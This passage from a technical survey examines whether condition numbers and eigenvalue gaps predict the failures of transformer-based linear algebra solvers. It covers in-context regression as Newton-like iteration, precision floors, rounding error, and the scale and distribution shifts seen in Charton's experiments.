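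Two wrong answers for M = diag(1, 1.001) illustrate the difference. The first is the exact answer for a perturbed matrix M + E, with both eigenvectors turned by 32 degrees. The second has the correct eigenvalues and first eigenvector, but its second eigenvector is turned.

| Eigenvectors turned by 32° | κ(H) | Difference between HᵀMH and Λ | Matrix for which the answer is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
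| Both | 1 | 0.13% | Symmetric, 0.1% from M |
| Only the second | 1.79 | 52.6% | Not symmetric, 0.06% from M |

The first answer passes easily even though it has two wrong eigenvectors, while the second has only one and fails by a factor of ten. The second answer's backward error is tiny in the ordinary sense, because it is the exact answer for [[1, −0.00062], [0, 1.001]], but that matrix is not symmetric.

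A structured backward error counts only changes that preserve a given property of the problem, in this case symmetry. For the second answer there is no such change. Suppose hᵢ and hⱼ are eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix B with eigenvalues λᵢ and λⱼ. Because B is symmetric, hⱼ·(Bhᵢ) = hᵢ·(Bhⱼ), which means that

(λᵢ − λⱼ)(hᵢ·hⱼ) = 0.

If the eigenvalues differ, the vectors must be perpendicular. A skewed H is therefore not the exact eigenvector matrix of any symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues, near M or far from it. (When eigenvalues coincide, skewed eigenvectors are possible. Every vector is an eigenvector of the identity matrix, for example.)

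Charton's solver is less precise than a conventional routine, and nothing in its design forces its eigenvectors to be nearly perpendicular. A conventional routine that worked to three digits would have larger errors than LAPACK, but it would still return nearly perpendicular eigenvectors. The network learned to do this for most matrices from examples alone.

### Would the gap have predicted the failures?

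The same calculation connects skewed eigenvectors to the gap. For approximate eigenvectors of length 1, with residuals rᵢ = Mhᵢ − λᵢhᵢ, it gives

|hᵢ·hⱼ| ≤ (‖rᵢ‖ + ‖rⱼ‖) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|.

If the residuals are small and the gap is wide, the two columns must be nearly perpendicular. So if the residuals are about the same size for every matrix, the columns can be far from perpendicular only where the gap is small, and the smallest gap would predict which matrices are at risk.

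Charton did not compare failures with gaps, and no one else appears to have published such a test for a learned solver. It would be simple to run:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of each of the 50,000 test matrices with a conventional routine, and divide the smallest gap by ‖M‖.
2. Choose the cut-off that best separates successes from failures on half of the matrices.
3. Apply it to the other half. Always predicting success would be right 92% of the time, so the cut-off has to do better than that.

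A further test of whether small gaps cause the failures is to replace H with the nearest orthogonal matrix. When several eigenvalues nearly coincide, their individual eigenvectors are unstable, but the subspace they span can be well determined. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) therefore groups eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues and compares the groups. If Charton's solver finds the right subspace and only skews the vectors within it, the replacement should make most of the failed answers pass. If the answers still fail, the columns of H were wrong in some other way.

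Charton's results on other kinds of matrix offer some indirect support for the role of eigenvalue gaps. One solver, trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues, passed on only 78% of new matrices of that kind but on 94% of matrices with random Gaussian entries, which it had not trained on. If accuracy depended only on familiarity with the training distribution, the solver would have done better on the Laplace matrices.

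Eigenvalue gaps correctly predict the order of the solver's pass rates. The eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix [[a, b], [b, d]] differ by √((a − d)² + 4b²), so they are close only if a is near d and b is near zero. When the entries are random, this takes two coincidences, and the chance of a gap below a small ε is proportional to ε². The same holds for larger symmetric matrices. Charton drew the eigenvalues of the Laplace matrices independently, so one coincidence is enough and the chance is proportional to ε, which makes close pairs much more common. Making all the Laplace eigenvalues positive confines them to half the range, and the solver's pass rate on those matrices was even lower, at 70%.

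These kinds of matrix also differ in other ways, such as how often they have very large eigenvalues, so only a test on individual matrices could confirm the explanation. The gap also cannot fully explain the failures. The fully trained 5 × 5 solver failed on 8% of matrices and the half-trained one on 30%, although both were given the same kind of matrix, with the same distribution of gaps. For 6 × 6 matrices, a network in Charton's first study with a different input encoding passed 82% of the time, compared with 43% in the second study. Any cut-off on the gap would therefore have to differ between solvers.

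The forecast also requires computing the eigenvalues to find the gaps, and the eigenvalues are part of the answer. The solver's own eigenvalues are accurate enough to reveal all but the smallest gaps, but they are available only after the solver has run, so using them would check its output rather than forecast its failures.

### Gaps in the theory of transformers

He, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers*, choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it approximates the power method. This method repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix until the direction with the largest eigenvalue dominates. Their error bound has the smallest gap between eigenvalues in the denominator. For later eigenvectors, the gap appears there several times because the method must remove each eigenvector before computing the next.

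In experiments with a trained transformer, the average cosine similarity between predicted and true eigenvectors fell from 0.95 for the first eigenvector to 0.45 for the fourth. Smaller gaps could explain this drop, since the lower eigenvalues of such random matrices tend to be closer together. He and colleagues suggest instead that the network may have had too few layers. They varied the size of the matrices, the number of layers and the number of eigenvectors, but not the gap. For images of handwritten digits, they suggest that large gaps might have hurt the network's performance on the first one or two components, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the classical bound.

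A theorem by Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, applies to a network that gradient descent has actually trained, although it is a simplified one that repeats the same attention layer L times. Its only training objective is to output a vector close to the leading eigenvector. Wu and colleagues prove that as training continues, each layer comes to perform one step of the power method. If the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is distinct, the sine of the angle between the output and the true eigenvector ends up between two multiples of

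(λ₂/λ₁)ᴸ,

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue and the multiples depend only on how the starting vector lies relative to the eigenvectors. With ten layers, this factor is 0.001 if λ₂ is half of λ₁, 0.35 if it is nine tenths, and 0.99 for eigenvalues of 1 and 1.001. Davis–Kahan gives only an upper limit on the error, but this result also gives a lower one, so a network of this kind must fail when the two eigenvalues are too close for its number of layers.

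## Solvers that iterate from layer to layer

Wu and colleagues' network finds eigenvectors by taking one step per layer. A network that solved linear equations this way would fail on ill-conditioned systems. A conventional iterative solver can continue until the residual is small enough, but a transformer with twelve layers stops after twelve steps, even if it is still far from the solution. The forward error would be large, whereas most of the inverses that failed Charton's test were close to the true ones.

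### Error after a fixed number of steps

Suppose the problem is to find w such that Xw = y. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly moves in the direction that reduces ‖Xw − y‖² fastest:

w ← w + sXᵀ(y − Xw),

where s is the step size. The method is solving the normal equations, Sw = Xᵀy with S = XᵀX. The condition number of S is the square of the condition number of X.

Each step multiplies the error in w by I − sS, so the component of the error along an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of 1 − sλ. If s is too large, the component with the largest eigenvalue overshoots and grows. If s is small, the component with the smallest eigenvalue hardly changes. The best compromise is s = 2/(λmax + λmin), which reduces the two extreme components at the same rate, by a factor per step of

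(κ(S) − 1) / (κ(S) + 1).

For κ(S) = 4, which corresponds to κ(X) = 2, this factor is 0.6, and twelve steps leave 0.2% of the initial error. For κ(S) = 100, which corresponds to a κ(X) of only 10, it is 0.98, and twelve steps leave 79%. These percentages are for the error components that shrink most slowly. Components with eigenvalues near the middle of the range disappear almost at once.

Newton's iteration is much faster. It improves an approximation M to the inverse of S by the rule M ← 2M − MSM, which squares the remaining error:

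I − (2M − MSM)S = (I − MS)².

k Newton steps starting from M = sI give exactly the same w as 2ᵏ gradient steps. The number of Newton steps needed therefore grows with log κ(S) rather than κ(S), although each step multiplies whole matrices together. The conjugate gradient method, which uses information from earlier steps to choose each new direction, falls between the two, with a guaranteed rate that depends on √κ(S).

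The table shows the largest κ(S) for which each method is certain to reduce the error to 5% of its initial size. (For conjugate gradients, the guarantee applies to a norm weighted by S.)

| Method | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 8 | 16 |
| Conjugate gradients | 43 | 170 |
| Newton's iteration | 2,700 | 11 million |

### Transformers on ill-conditioned regression

The first evidence about which method a transformer resembles came from in-context linear regression. The prompt contains examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow an unknown linear rule yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Since w changes with every prompt, the network must in effect solve a new linear system each time, with the xᵢ as the rows of X.

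Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer network on problems with 20 unknowns and up to 40 examples. They froze the network and trained a separate output layer on the internal state after each layer to get a prediction at every depth. On well-conditioned data, each layer from the third to the ninth advanced the prediction by about three Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the prediction grew exponentially with depth.

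For the ill-conditioned version, Fu and colleagues drew the examples from distributions whose covariance matrix had ten eigenvalues of 100 and ten of 1. They chose the eigenvectors at random for each prompt, so the network could not learn one fixed correction. Its last layers still matched about 21 Newton steps, as they had on the well-conditioned data, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge.

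Both numbers are higher than the formulas give for κ = 100, where reaching a 5% error takes about 8 Newton steps or 150 gradient steps. One reason is that a matrix S built from at most 40 random examples usually has a larger κ than the true covariance matrix. Another is that Fu and colleagues started Newton's iteration from a multiple of S instead of the identity, which roughly doubles the number of steps.

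The network may be running a method other than Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues prove that k + 8 layers are enough for k Newton steps, but their trained network matched 21 steps with 12 layers, so it was not using that construction. It also matched BFGS, and they claim only that it approximates some fast method of this class. They tested the network on its training distribution, so the results show that 12 layers can handle this level of ill-conditioning but not where the network would begin to fail.

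*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that performs T Newton steps in T + 3 layers of linear attention, which omits the usual softmax normalisation. The depth required therefore grows with log κ, where κ is the condition number, compared with κ for earlier constructions based on gradient descent. These results about κ are theoretical, and the main experiments did not vary it.

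In those experiments, networks with one to six layers produced outputs between those of Newton's iteration and a variant that cubes the remaining error at each step. Giannou and colleagues explain this by comparing the highest matrix power each method reaches. A linear attention layer can multiply three copies of a matrix, so two layers reach the ninth power, while two Newton steps reach the seventh and two steps of the cubing variant reach the seventeenth.

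Adding layers beyond the fourth did not help significantly, which Giannou and colleagues attribute to difficulties in training. A network may therefore perform fewer useful steps than its depth allows. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to κ. When one coordinate of the test input went beyond the range common in training, about ±15, the prediction stopped being linear in that coordinate. The test input is not part of S, so no one could have predicted this failure from κ(S).

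### The same update rule under three constraints

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, worked out the update from the network's weights instead of comparing its outputs with known methods. They trained linear-attention transformers to fill in a missing corner of a 20 × 20 matrix:

[[A, C], [B, D]], with the 2 × 2 block D hidden.

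The matrices had rank 10 and condition numbers around 1,000. When block A has the same rank as the whole matrix, the three visible blocks determine the fourth, D. Regression is the special case where D is a single number.

Lutz and colleagues trained the network under three different constraints. In one version, the network had full access to the data. In another, they compressed the attention to five dimensions, and in the third they divided the data among attention heads that stood for separate computers. After they removed small weights and merged similar ones, all three versions reduced to the same rule. With full access, each layer performs

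A ← A − ηAAᵀA / ‖A‖²,

along with matching updates to B, C and D. The extracted rule reproduced the network's internal state at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006.

The rule changes each singular value σ of A to σ(1 − ησ²/‖A‖²), which shrinks large singular values more than small ones. Lutz and colleagues set η = 1/3 in their convergence proof. The largest singular value then shrinks by a third at each layer while the smallest barely changes, so κ(A) also falls by about a third. κ(A) takes about 16 layers to fall from 1,000 to 2, after which the error falls very quickly. The number of layers needed therefore grows with log κ, as for Newton's iteration.

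The trained networks had η close to 1 and did not compute ‖A‖ for each input. Training had fixed the step size in the weights to suit the largest ‖A‖ typically found in a training batch. According to the extracted rule, if ‖A‖ is more than about 1.4 times that value, the first layer increases the largest singular value instead of reducing it. Doubling every entry of a matrix could therefore make the solver fail even though κ stays the same.

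When the data were split between computers, the number of steps depended on both κ and how much the computers' data overlapped. In tests of the extracted algorithm, Lutz and colleagues held the largest condition number on any one computer fixed and found that greater overlap increased the number of steps.

### Falling condition numbers inside a network

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, reported a similar effect in transformers with ordinary softmax attention. Each problem was a system Xw = y with 15 equations and 15 unknowns, where X had random Gaussian entries. As in the regression experiments, the network had to predict wᵀx for a new x. The researchers trained ten networks at each of nine depths, from 1 to 30 layers. At every layer, they rotated the coordinates at random before the attention step and reversed the rotation afterwards.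 This made the weights easier to interpret, but ordinary transformers have no such rotations and may learn something different.

In the 30-layer networks, each layer approximately multiplied both sides of the system by the same matrix C, replacing X with CX and y with Cy. The original w still solves the new system, but the condition number can change. The median κ of XXᵀ fell from about 3,000 at the input to below 10 at the best layer. XXᵀ has the same eigenvalues as XᵀX, so the median κ(X) fell from about 55 to about 3. By comparison, thirty steps of gradient descent at κ(S) = 3,000 would remove only 2% of the error in the slowest component.

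Numerical analysts call this kind of transformation preconditioning, and they normally use it to prepare a system for another solver. The networks learned it even though they were trained only to make accurate final predictions. Training did not directly reward a lower κ, which may explain why κ sometimes rose again, particularly near the last layers. Lutz and colleagues turned the update into a separate algorithm with no learned parts, and it reduced the condition numbers of all 31 real-world matrices they tried.

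They also compared the networks with gradient descent and conjugate gradients, giving each method as many steps as the network had layers. Neither method's errors followed the same pattern as the networks'. Across the test problems, the errors of separately trained 30-layer networks correlated at about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with those of either classical method.

The correlation of 0.8 overstates how well one network's errors predict another's. Lutz and colleagues split the trained networks into two groups and compared the groups' average errors, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to a single network. If each group had five networks with errors of similar size, a correlation of 0.8 between the averages would correspond to only about 0.44 between two individual networks.

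The same study contains fairly direct evidence that shallow networks stop before the iteration converges. An exact solver multiplies the component of the data along each eigenvector by 1/λ, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so small eigenvalues require the most amplification. The networks' measured amplification came closer to 1/λ as their depth increased, including at small eigenvalues.

### Measuring the threshold for each model

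The method also varies with the task. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, trained 12-layer transformers to fit curved functions instead of linear ones. The corresponding linear system is (K + λI)w = y, where K records how similar each pair of examples is and λ allows for noise. The errors from layer to layer most closely followed those of Richardson iteration applied to a rescaled version of the equations. Richardson iteration repeatedly adds a multiple of the residual to the current answer. Conjugate gradients levelled off within a few steps, and ordinary gradient descent was too slow.

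For N examples, the condition number of K + λI is at most 1 + N/λ, so the noise term limits how ill-conditioned the system can be. Yan and colleagues also tested the networks at noise levels different from the one used in training. The results suggest that training had fixed λ in the weights. If so, the relevant condition number depends partly on the network and cannot be calculated from the new examples alone.

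A threshold on κ therefore does not carry over from one learned solver to another, even between networks of the same depth. With twelve steps and a 5% tolerance, gradient descent begins to fail when κ(S) reaches about 8, and Newton's iteration when it reaches about 2,700. Other features of the matrix can matter more than κ. For example, the conjugate gradient method solves a system in two steps if its matrix has only two distinct eigenvalues, however large their ratio.

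We also can't infer a threshold's cause from its position. Twelve Newton steps give a threshold of κ(X) ≈ 52, almost the same as the 51.5 that Charton found for inversion. But the small forward errors suggest that three-digit rounding explains Charton's threshold, and if so, the match is a coincidence.

To measure a solver's threshold, one could generate matrices with chosen singular values, keep their size within the training range, and raise κ until the answers fail. For each κ, some of the true solutions should lie along the directions that X shrinks most, because an iterative method finds those components last. Repeating the test with deeper networks would help identify the cause. If the solver has too few steps, doubling the depth should double the threshold for something like gradient descent and raise it far more for something like Newton's iteration. If rounding is the cause, more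 depth should make little difference, but computing with more digits should help. More depth also won't help once the network reaches its precision floor, or if it isn't running a numerical algorithm.

### Backward error can fall long before forward error

An iterative method can stop too early and still leave a small residual. Richardson iteration, for instance, has a backward error of at most 1/k after k steps on any positive semidefinite system. The example below uses A = diag(1, 0.0001), which has κ = 10,000, and a step size of 1. Its backward errors allow changes only to A, as in Dereziński and colleagues' definition.

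| b | True solution | Steps | Residual relative to b | Backward error | Forward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.0001) | (1, 1) | 12 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 71% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10,000) | 12 | 99.9% | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10,000) | 100 | 99% | 1.0% | 99% |

In the first row, Richardson iteration finds the first unknown in one step but has made almost no progress on the second after twelve. The second unknown contributes so little to Ax that the residual is already tiny, so a residual check would accept this answer even though one of its two entries is almost entirely wrong.

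For b = (0, 1), the residual remains large but the computed answer grows by nearly 1 at every step. After 100 steps its length is about 100, so changing A by 1% is enough to account for a residual of length 1. The proof by Dereziński and colleagues applies the same comparison to every eigenvector. With A scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, divided by the corresponding component of the answer, is

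λ(1 − λ)ᵏ / (1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ),

which is never more than 1/k.

κ does not appear in this bound because a solver that is allowed a backward error of 1% can solve an easier problem nearby. Adding 0.01‖A‖ to each diagonal entry of a positive semidefinite matrix changes it by 1% and brings κ down to at most 101. Dereziński and colleagues use this idea to derive bounds that show faster convergence for conjugate gradients. They also designed a method that minimises the backward error directly, with a bound of 3/(k² − 1) after k steps, or about 2% after twelve. All these bounds assume exact arithmetic.

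None of them guarantees an accurate solution when κ is large. With a backward error of 1/k, the error rule bounds the forward error only once k exceeds κ, which would take more than 10,000 steps for this A.

The 1/k bound also does not extend to gradient descent on the normal equations, the method that early work on in-context regression proposed for transformers. Dereziński and colleagues prove that for every invertible X there is a right-hand side for which the backward error after k steps is at least κ(X)/(ek), where e ≈ 2.718, for all k up to κ(X)² − 1. This lower bound is 31% for κ(X) = 10 and twelve steps, and the actual backward error for the right-hand side used in their proof is 78%. Twelve steps of Richardson iteration on a positive semidefinite system would leave a backward error of at most 8.3%.

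A forecast based on κ alone requires the backward error to vary much less than κ, which gradient descent on the normal equations does not guarantee. Yan and colleagues' networks come closer to meeting this condition. Their kernel systems are positive semidefinite, and the 1/k bound holds for the rescaled version of Richardson iteration if the backward error is measured in the rescaled variables. But the bound applies to the iteration itself, which the trained networks only approximate.

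## What sets the size of a learned solver's own error

κ can forecast failures only if the solver's backward error is about the same on every input. In a conventional stable routine, that error comes only from rounding. Networks round too, but training usually leaves a larger error even on familiar problems, and the error can grow much further on problems unlike the training examples. Studies of learned solvers mostly report forward errors or pass rates, not backward errors. But when two sets of problems have the same κ and a solver does far worse on one of them, the difference must come from the solver.

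### Rounding inside the network

Most networks run in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic, and some in 8-bit. Several recent papers use condition numbers to study how the resulting rounding errors grow from layer to layer. These condition numbers describe the network's arithmetic and have no fixed relation to the κ of the problem it solves.

Let y be the true solution, ŷ the answer the network would give in exact arithmetic, and ỹ the answer it actually gives. The total error is

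ỹ − y = (ỹ − ŷ) + (ŷ − y).

The first bracket is the rounding error, which depends on the network's internal condition numbers. The second is the error that would remain even if the network computed with unlimited precision.

For example, a network could compute the function f(x) = x as 1000x − 999x. The problem has a condition number of 1, but the subtraction has a condition number of 1,999. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the unit roundoff is about 0.05%, rounding the two products could change the answer by almost 100%. By contrast, a network meant to invert matrices that returns the identity matrix for every input makes no rounding error, but its answer is almost always wrong.

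El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, analysed rounding one component at a time. A typical layer multiplies its inputs hᵢ by weights wᵢ, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The condition number of the sum is

Σ|wᵢhᵢ| / |Σwᵢhᵢ|,

which is large when big terms cancel. The bound on each component's rounding error is proportional to this number times the condition number of the function. El arar and colleagues' algorithm runs each layer in low precision, uses the output to estimate which components are sensitive, and recomputes only those in higher precision. On small image classifiers, with 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, it was often more accurate than 8-bit alone and cheaper than 16-bit throughout.

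Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derived error bounds for the parts of a transformer and then for the whole network. One part is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Software normally subtracts the largest score from all of them first to avoid overflow, which makes the result at most four times as sensitive to perturbations. The worst-case bound for the whole network depends on the size of its weights and on the growth of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Actual errors may be much smaller than this bound.

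In *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, Baek (2026) tested whether such quantities can predict which inputs will have large rounding errors in GPT-2, an early language model. Baek estimated the rounding error arising in each layer, allowed for its amplification by later layers, and compared the total with the actual difference between a 16-bit and a 32-bit run. The correlation was positive in all 18 experiments and averaged 0.37, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. When the estimate left out amplification by later layers, the correlation averaged 0.21. Baek excludes approximation and generalisation error, which is the second bracket above.

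None of these papers connects rounding with a learned solver's wrong answers. El arar and colleagues came closest by finding that 8-bit rounding made image classifiers less accurate, but they did not examine whether the condition numbers predicted which images the classifiers got wrong.

Rounding errors seem too small to matter often for learned solvers. In Baek's training experiments, 16-bit arithmetic changed GPT-2's final internal state by about 0.12%. To first order, this change is proportional to the unit roundoff, which is 8,192 times smaller in 32-bit arithmetic. The same network in 32-bit would therefore be off by roughly 0.000015%. In the studies below, networks trained to output solutions directly have typical errors of about 0.01% or more. Rounding could still change a digit when a solver outputs digits as tokens and two tokens have almost the same probability.

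### The precision floor

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues measured how accurate a transformer can become on familiar problems. They trained networks to solve exactly solvable systems of 20 equations in 5 unknowns. In 32-bit arithmetic, the mean squared error could in principle fall to about 10⁻¹⁴.

At first, each added layer improved accuracy more than a step of gradient descent does, as Fu and colleagues had also found. But the gains soon shrank. Networks with 64 layers were hardly better than those with 32, and the best had a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until its error reached rounding level, almost a million times lower.

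Squaring the errors makes the gap look larger than it is. The unknowns were typically about 1 in size, so a squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 0.0001, or 0.01%. That is about a thousand times rounding level, but still good enough for many purposes.

A forecast from κ would still work with a floor like this. The backward error of a linear system is never much larger than the forward error, so here it was typically 0.01% or less. If it stayed at 0.01% on every matrix, a learned solver would behave like a conventional one with fewer digits, and the error rule would guarantee a forward error below 5% for any κ up to about 250.

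However, Liu and colleagues report an average, and the error can still vary widely between inputs. The average would also be 10⁻⁸ if one problem in 10,000 had an error of 1% and all the others were nearly perfect. They also didn't vary κ in these experiments, so the results don't show whether the floor is the same for ill-conditioned matrices.

### Why multiplication is difficult

To find the cause of the floor, Liu and colleagues split gradient descent into three simpler operations: copying numbers from one position to another, taking sums with fixed weights, and multiplying pairs of input numbers. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to a squared error of 10⁻⁸, but even eight-layer ones reached only 10⁻⁶ on the multiplication. More attention heads and wider layers helped little. Training a one-layer network a thousand times longer reduced the squared error by a factor of 100 to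 1,000, so reaching rounding level this way would take a very large amount of compute.

Gradient descent requires such products. Each step, Aᵀ(b − Ax), multiplies the entries of A by the current estimate x, and then by the residual b − Ax. All of these numbers change from one problem to the next, so a network cannot store any of them as fixed weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square its inputs exactly. A short argument shows this for causal attention, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The first position attends only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. Its output is therefore a linear function of its input, and no linear function equals x² for every x.

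This limit applies to attention alone. Transformers usually also have feed-forward layers, and *NLAFormer* (2025) gives constructions for ten basic linear algebra operations, including pointwise multiplication, using a design with such layers. A complete transformer may therefore be able to represent multiplication, but in the experiments ordinary training did not produce a high-precision version of it.

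### Getting below the floor

Liu and colleagues used two kinds of network that have multiplication built in: linear attention and a gated convolution called BaseConv, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input. When they set the weights of a BaseConv network by hand to perform gradient descent, it reached a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors did not build up much even over 100 layers.

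BaseConv networks trained to output solutions directly were no more accurate than transformers, and the largest had a squared error 100 times that of transformers of the same size. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the networks the easier task of computing a single step of gradient descent from the current estimate.

Progress on this task stalled because of training noise. Each update uses a random batch of problems, and near the error floor the differences between batches' updates outweighed the improvement they shared. Liu and colleagues measured how well updates from different batches agreed, and lowered the learning rate when agreement was high and raised it when agreement was low. They also averaged successive updates, which alone reduced the squared error by a factor of up to 100,000.

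With this method, three-layer networks computed a step with a squared error of about 10⁻¹³. Liu and colleagues then used the trained network inside an ordinary gradient descent loop to supply the direction of each step. The solutions had a squared error of around 10⁻¹², which they describe as 100,000 times better than that of their largest directly trained transformers.

In such a loop, the effect of κ becomes easier to predict. With S = AᵀA and true solution x\*, the exact gradient is S(x − x\*). If the network's version is off by δ, the loop settles where the two cancel:

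x − x\* = −S⁻¹δ.

The final error is at most ‖δ‖ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of S. If δ has about the same size on every problem, a user can calculate from the matrix alone how large the error could be. The loop runs until it converges, so it doesn't fail for lack of layers.

The networks could learn up to four steps at once, with a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰, but training became unstable with more than four. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers inside a network, made training stable again but increased the error at least 1,000-fold.

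Liu and colleagues also tried the method on simple differential equations. Each problem gave the network 25 examples of how an unknown equation responded to different inputs, and the network had to predict the solution for a new input at a given time. These problems reduce to least-squares systems with κ of about 10⁸. Twelve-layer transformers had a squared error of about 10⁻⁴, and transformers with 24 layers did no better than those with 4. The BaseConv loop reached about 10⁻¹⁰. Such a small error is possible at this κ because the score depended on a prediction made from the system's unknowns. The individual unknowns are very sensitive, but a prediction can be accurate even when they are inaccurate, just as a wrong solution can leave a tiny residual.

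### The same condition numbers, but unfamiliar matrices

The clearest evidence against a uniform error comes from Charton's 2022 study. He trained solvers to invert 5 × 5 symmetric matrices with various eigenvalue distributions, then tested each solver on all the distributions. One was the semicircle law, which is typical of symmetric matrices with independent random entries. Another, the absolute semicircle, was the distribution of the absolute values of eigenvalues drawn from that law.

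For a symmetric matrix, κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest absolute eigenvalue, so making the negative eigenvalues positive does not change it. The measured medians are 9.4 and 9.5, and 90% of the matrices in each set have κ below about 52. A rule like "κ below 62 means success" would therefore predict success for more than 90% of the matrices in either set.

The solver trained on semicircle matrices passed on 81% of new ones but only 1% of absolute-semicircle matrices. The absolute-semicircle matrices aren't intrinsically harder, because a solver trained on them passed 84% of the time. That solver failed on almost every semicircle matrix. The table gives pass rates for five of Charton's seven distributions, with the median κ of each test set.

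| Trained on | Semicircle (κ 9.4) | Absolute semicircle (κ 9.5) | Laplace (κ 14.1) | Absolute Laplace (κ 14.3) | Marchenko–Pastur (κ 190) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 81% | 1% | 26% | 17% | 0% |
| Laplace | 65% | 76% | 49% | 58% | 7% |
| Absolute semicircle | 0% | 84% | 2% | 59% | 5% |
| Absolute Laplace | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 17% |
| Marchenko–Pastur | 0% | 85% | 2% | 66% | 16% |

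The last three solvers were trained only on matrices whose eigenvalues were all positive, and they fail on almost everything else. They pass on 2% of Laplace matrices. That is close to the 3.1%, or 1 in 32, that would have all positive eigenvalues if each of the five were equally likely to be positive or negative. Charton noticed the same pattern when he trained solvers to compute eigenvalues. Those trained on matrices with all positive eigenvalues were right on 4% to 5% of the mixed sets.

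The Laplace solver handles positive matrices much better than the semicircle solver does. One likely reason is that its training data contained more of them. The Laplace eigenvalues are independent, so about one matrix in 32 was positive. In a matrix with independent random entries, the eigenvalues tend to repel one another and spread out on both sides of zero. For Gaussian entries, only about one 5 × 5 matrix in 7,000 has all its eigenvalues positive. Two other solvers trained with independent eigenvalues, uniform and Gaussian, also did well on absolute-semicircle matrices, with pass rates of 76% and 71%.

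A solver's error can vary at a given condition number κ, even on matrices like those it was trained on. The Laplace and absolute-Laplace sets have nearly the same condition numbers, and a separate solver was trained on each, but the Laplace solver passed on 49% of its matrices and the absolute-Laplace solver on 75%. Matrices with eigenvalues of both signs seem harder to learn, perhaps because the signs can be combined in many ways, while eigenvalues that are all positive allow only one combination.

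### Changes of scale

Multiplying a matrix by a constant multiplies its eigenvalues by the same constant, so if M has eigenvalues λ, then 1.3M has eigenvalues 1.3λ. The multiplication changes neither κ nor the relative sizes of the eigenvalue gaps, so a conventional routine is about equally accurate on M and 1.3M.

Charton's first study took a transformer trained to compute eigenvalues and tested it on matrices of different scales. It was right 96% of the time at 0.6 to 1.0 times the training scale, 26% at 1.1 times, and 2% at 1.3 times. It also failed on every matrix at 0.2 times the training scale. Training on a mixture of scales solved the problem.

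The failures at larger scales may come from individual entries that fall outside the training range. The training entries were usually uniform between −10 and 10, and a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix has 15 independent entries. If all of them are 1.1 times larger, the chance that none exceeds 10 in magnitude is (1/1.1)¹⁵, or 24%. At 1.3 times, the chance is 2.0%. The observed accuracies were almost the same, at 26% and 2%, which suggests that a single entry outside the range was usually enough to make the solver fail.

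The number encoding may explain the failures at larger scales. With three significant digits, 9.99 becomes 999 × 10⁻², but 10.5 becomes 105 × 10⁻¹. If the largest entry in training was 10, an exponent of −1 almost never appeared in the solver's training inputs. The encoding cannot explain the failures at 0.2 times the scale, where each entry is within the range seen in training, but matrices made up entirely of such small entries were extremely rare.

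Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in a network that works with real numbers directly, so their result does not depend on tokens. They trained a 12-layer transformer on matrices with κ = 5 and a fixed largest singular value. For the test, they left the matrices unchanged but made the true solutions, and therefore b, ten times larger. The squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, whereas it would have grown 100-fold if the relative error had stayed the same.

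The relative error therefore rose about 1,000-fold with no change in κ. By the error rule, the forward error is at most about 2κ = 10 times the backward error, so the backward error must have risen roughly 100-fold or more. This clearly violates the requirement that the backward error be uniform.

High precision on the training distribution did not prevent this. The two kinds of network that Liu and colleagues trained to compute single steps were about equally precise on familiar problems. On the larger solutions, the BaseConv loop lost about 10,000 times less accuracy than the transformer. With linear attention, the loop did almost as badly as the transformer, and it diverged once the solutions were more than about four times their usual size. Evidently, networks that agree closely on familiar inputs can have learned different functions.

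Applying one trained layer repeatedly may reduce a learned solver's error in some cases. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) did this for logistic regression, a standard method for sorting data into two classes. The estimates got closer to the true classifier with more repetitions, whether the inputs followed a Gaussian, Laplace or uniform distribution.

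For linear problems, users can often remove the effect of scale by dividing the matrix by a constant to bring it into the training range, running the solver and rescaling the answer. No such simple step turns a matrix with negative eigenvalues into one with only positive eigenvalues and the same κ, unless all the eigenvalues are negative.

### Where the condition number still predicts failure

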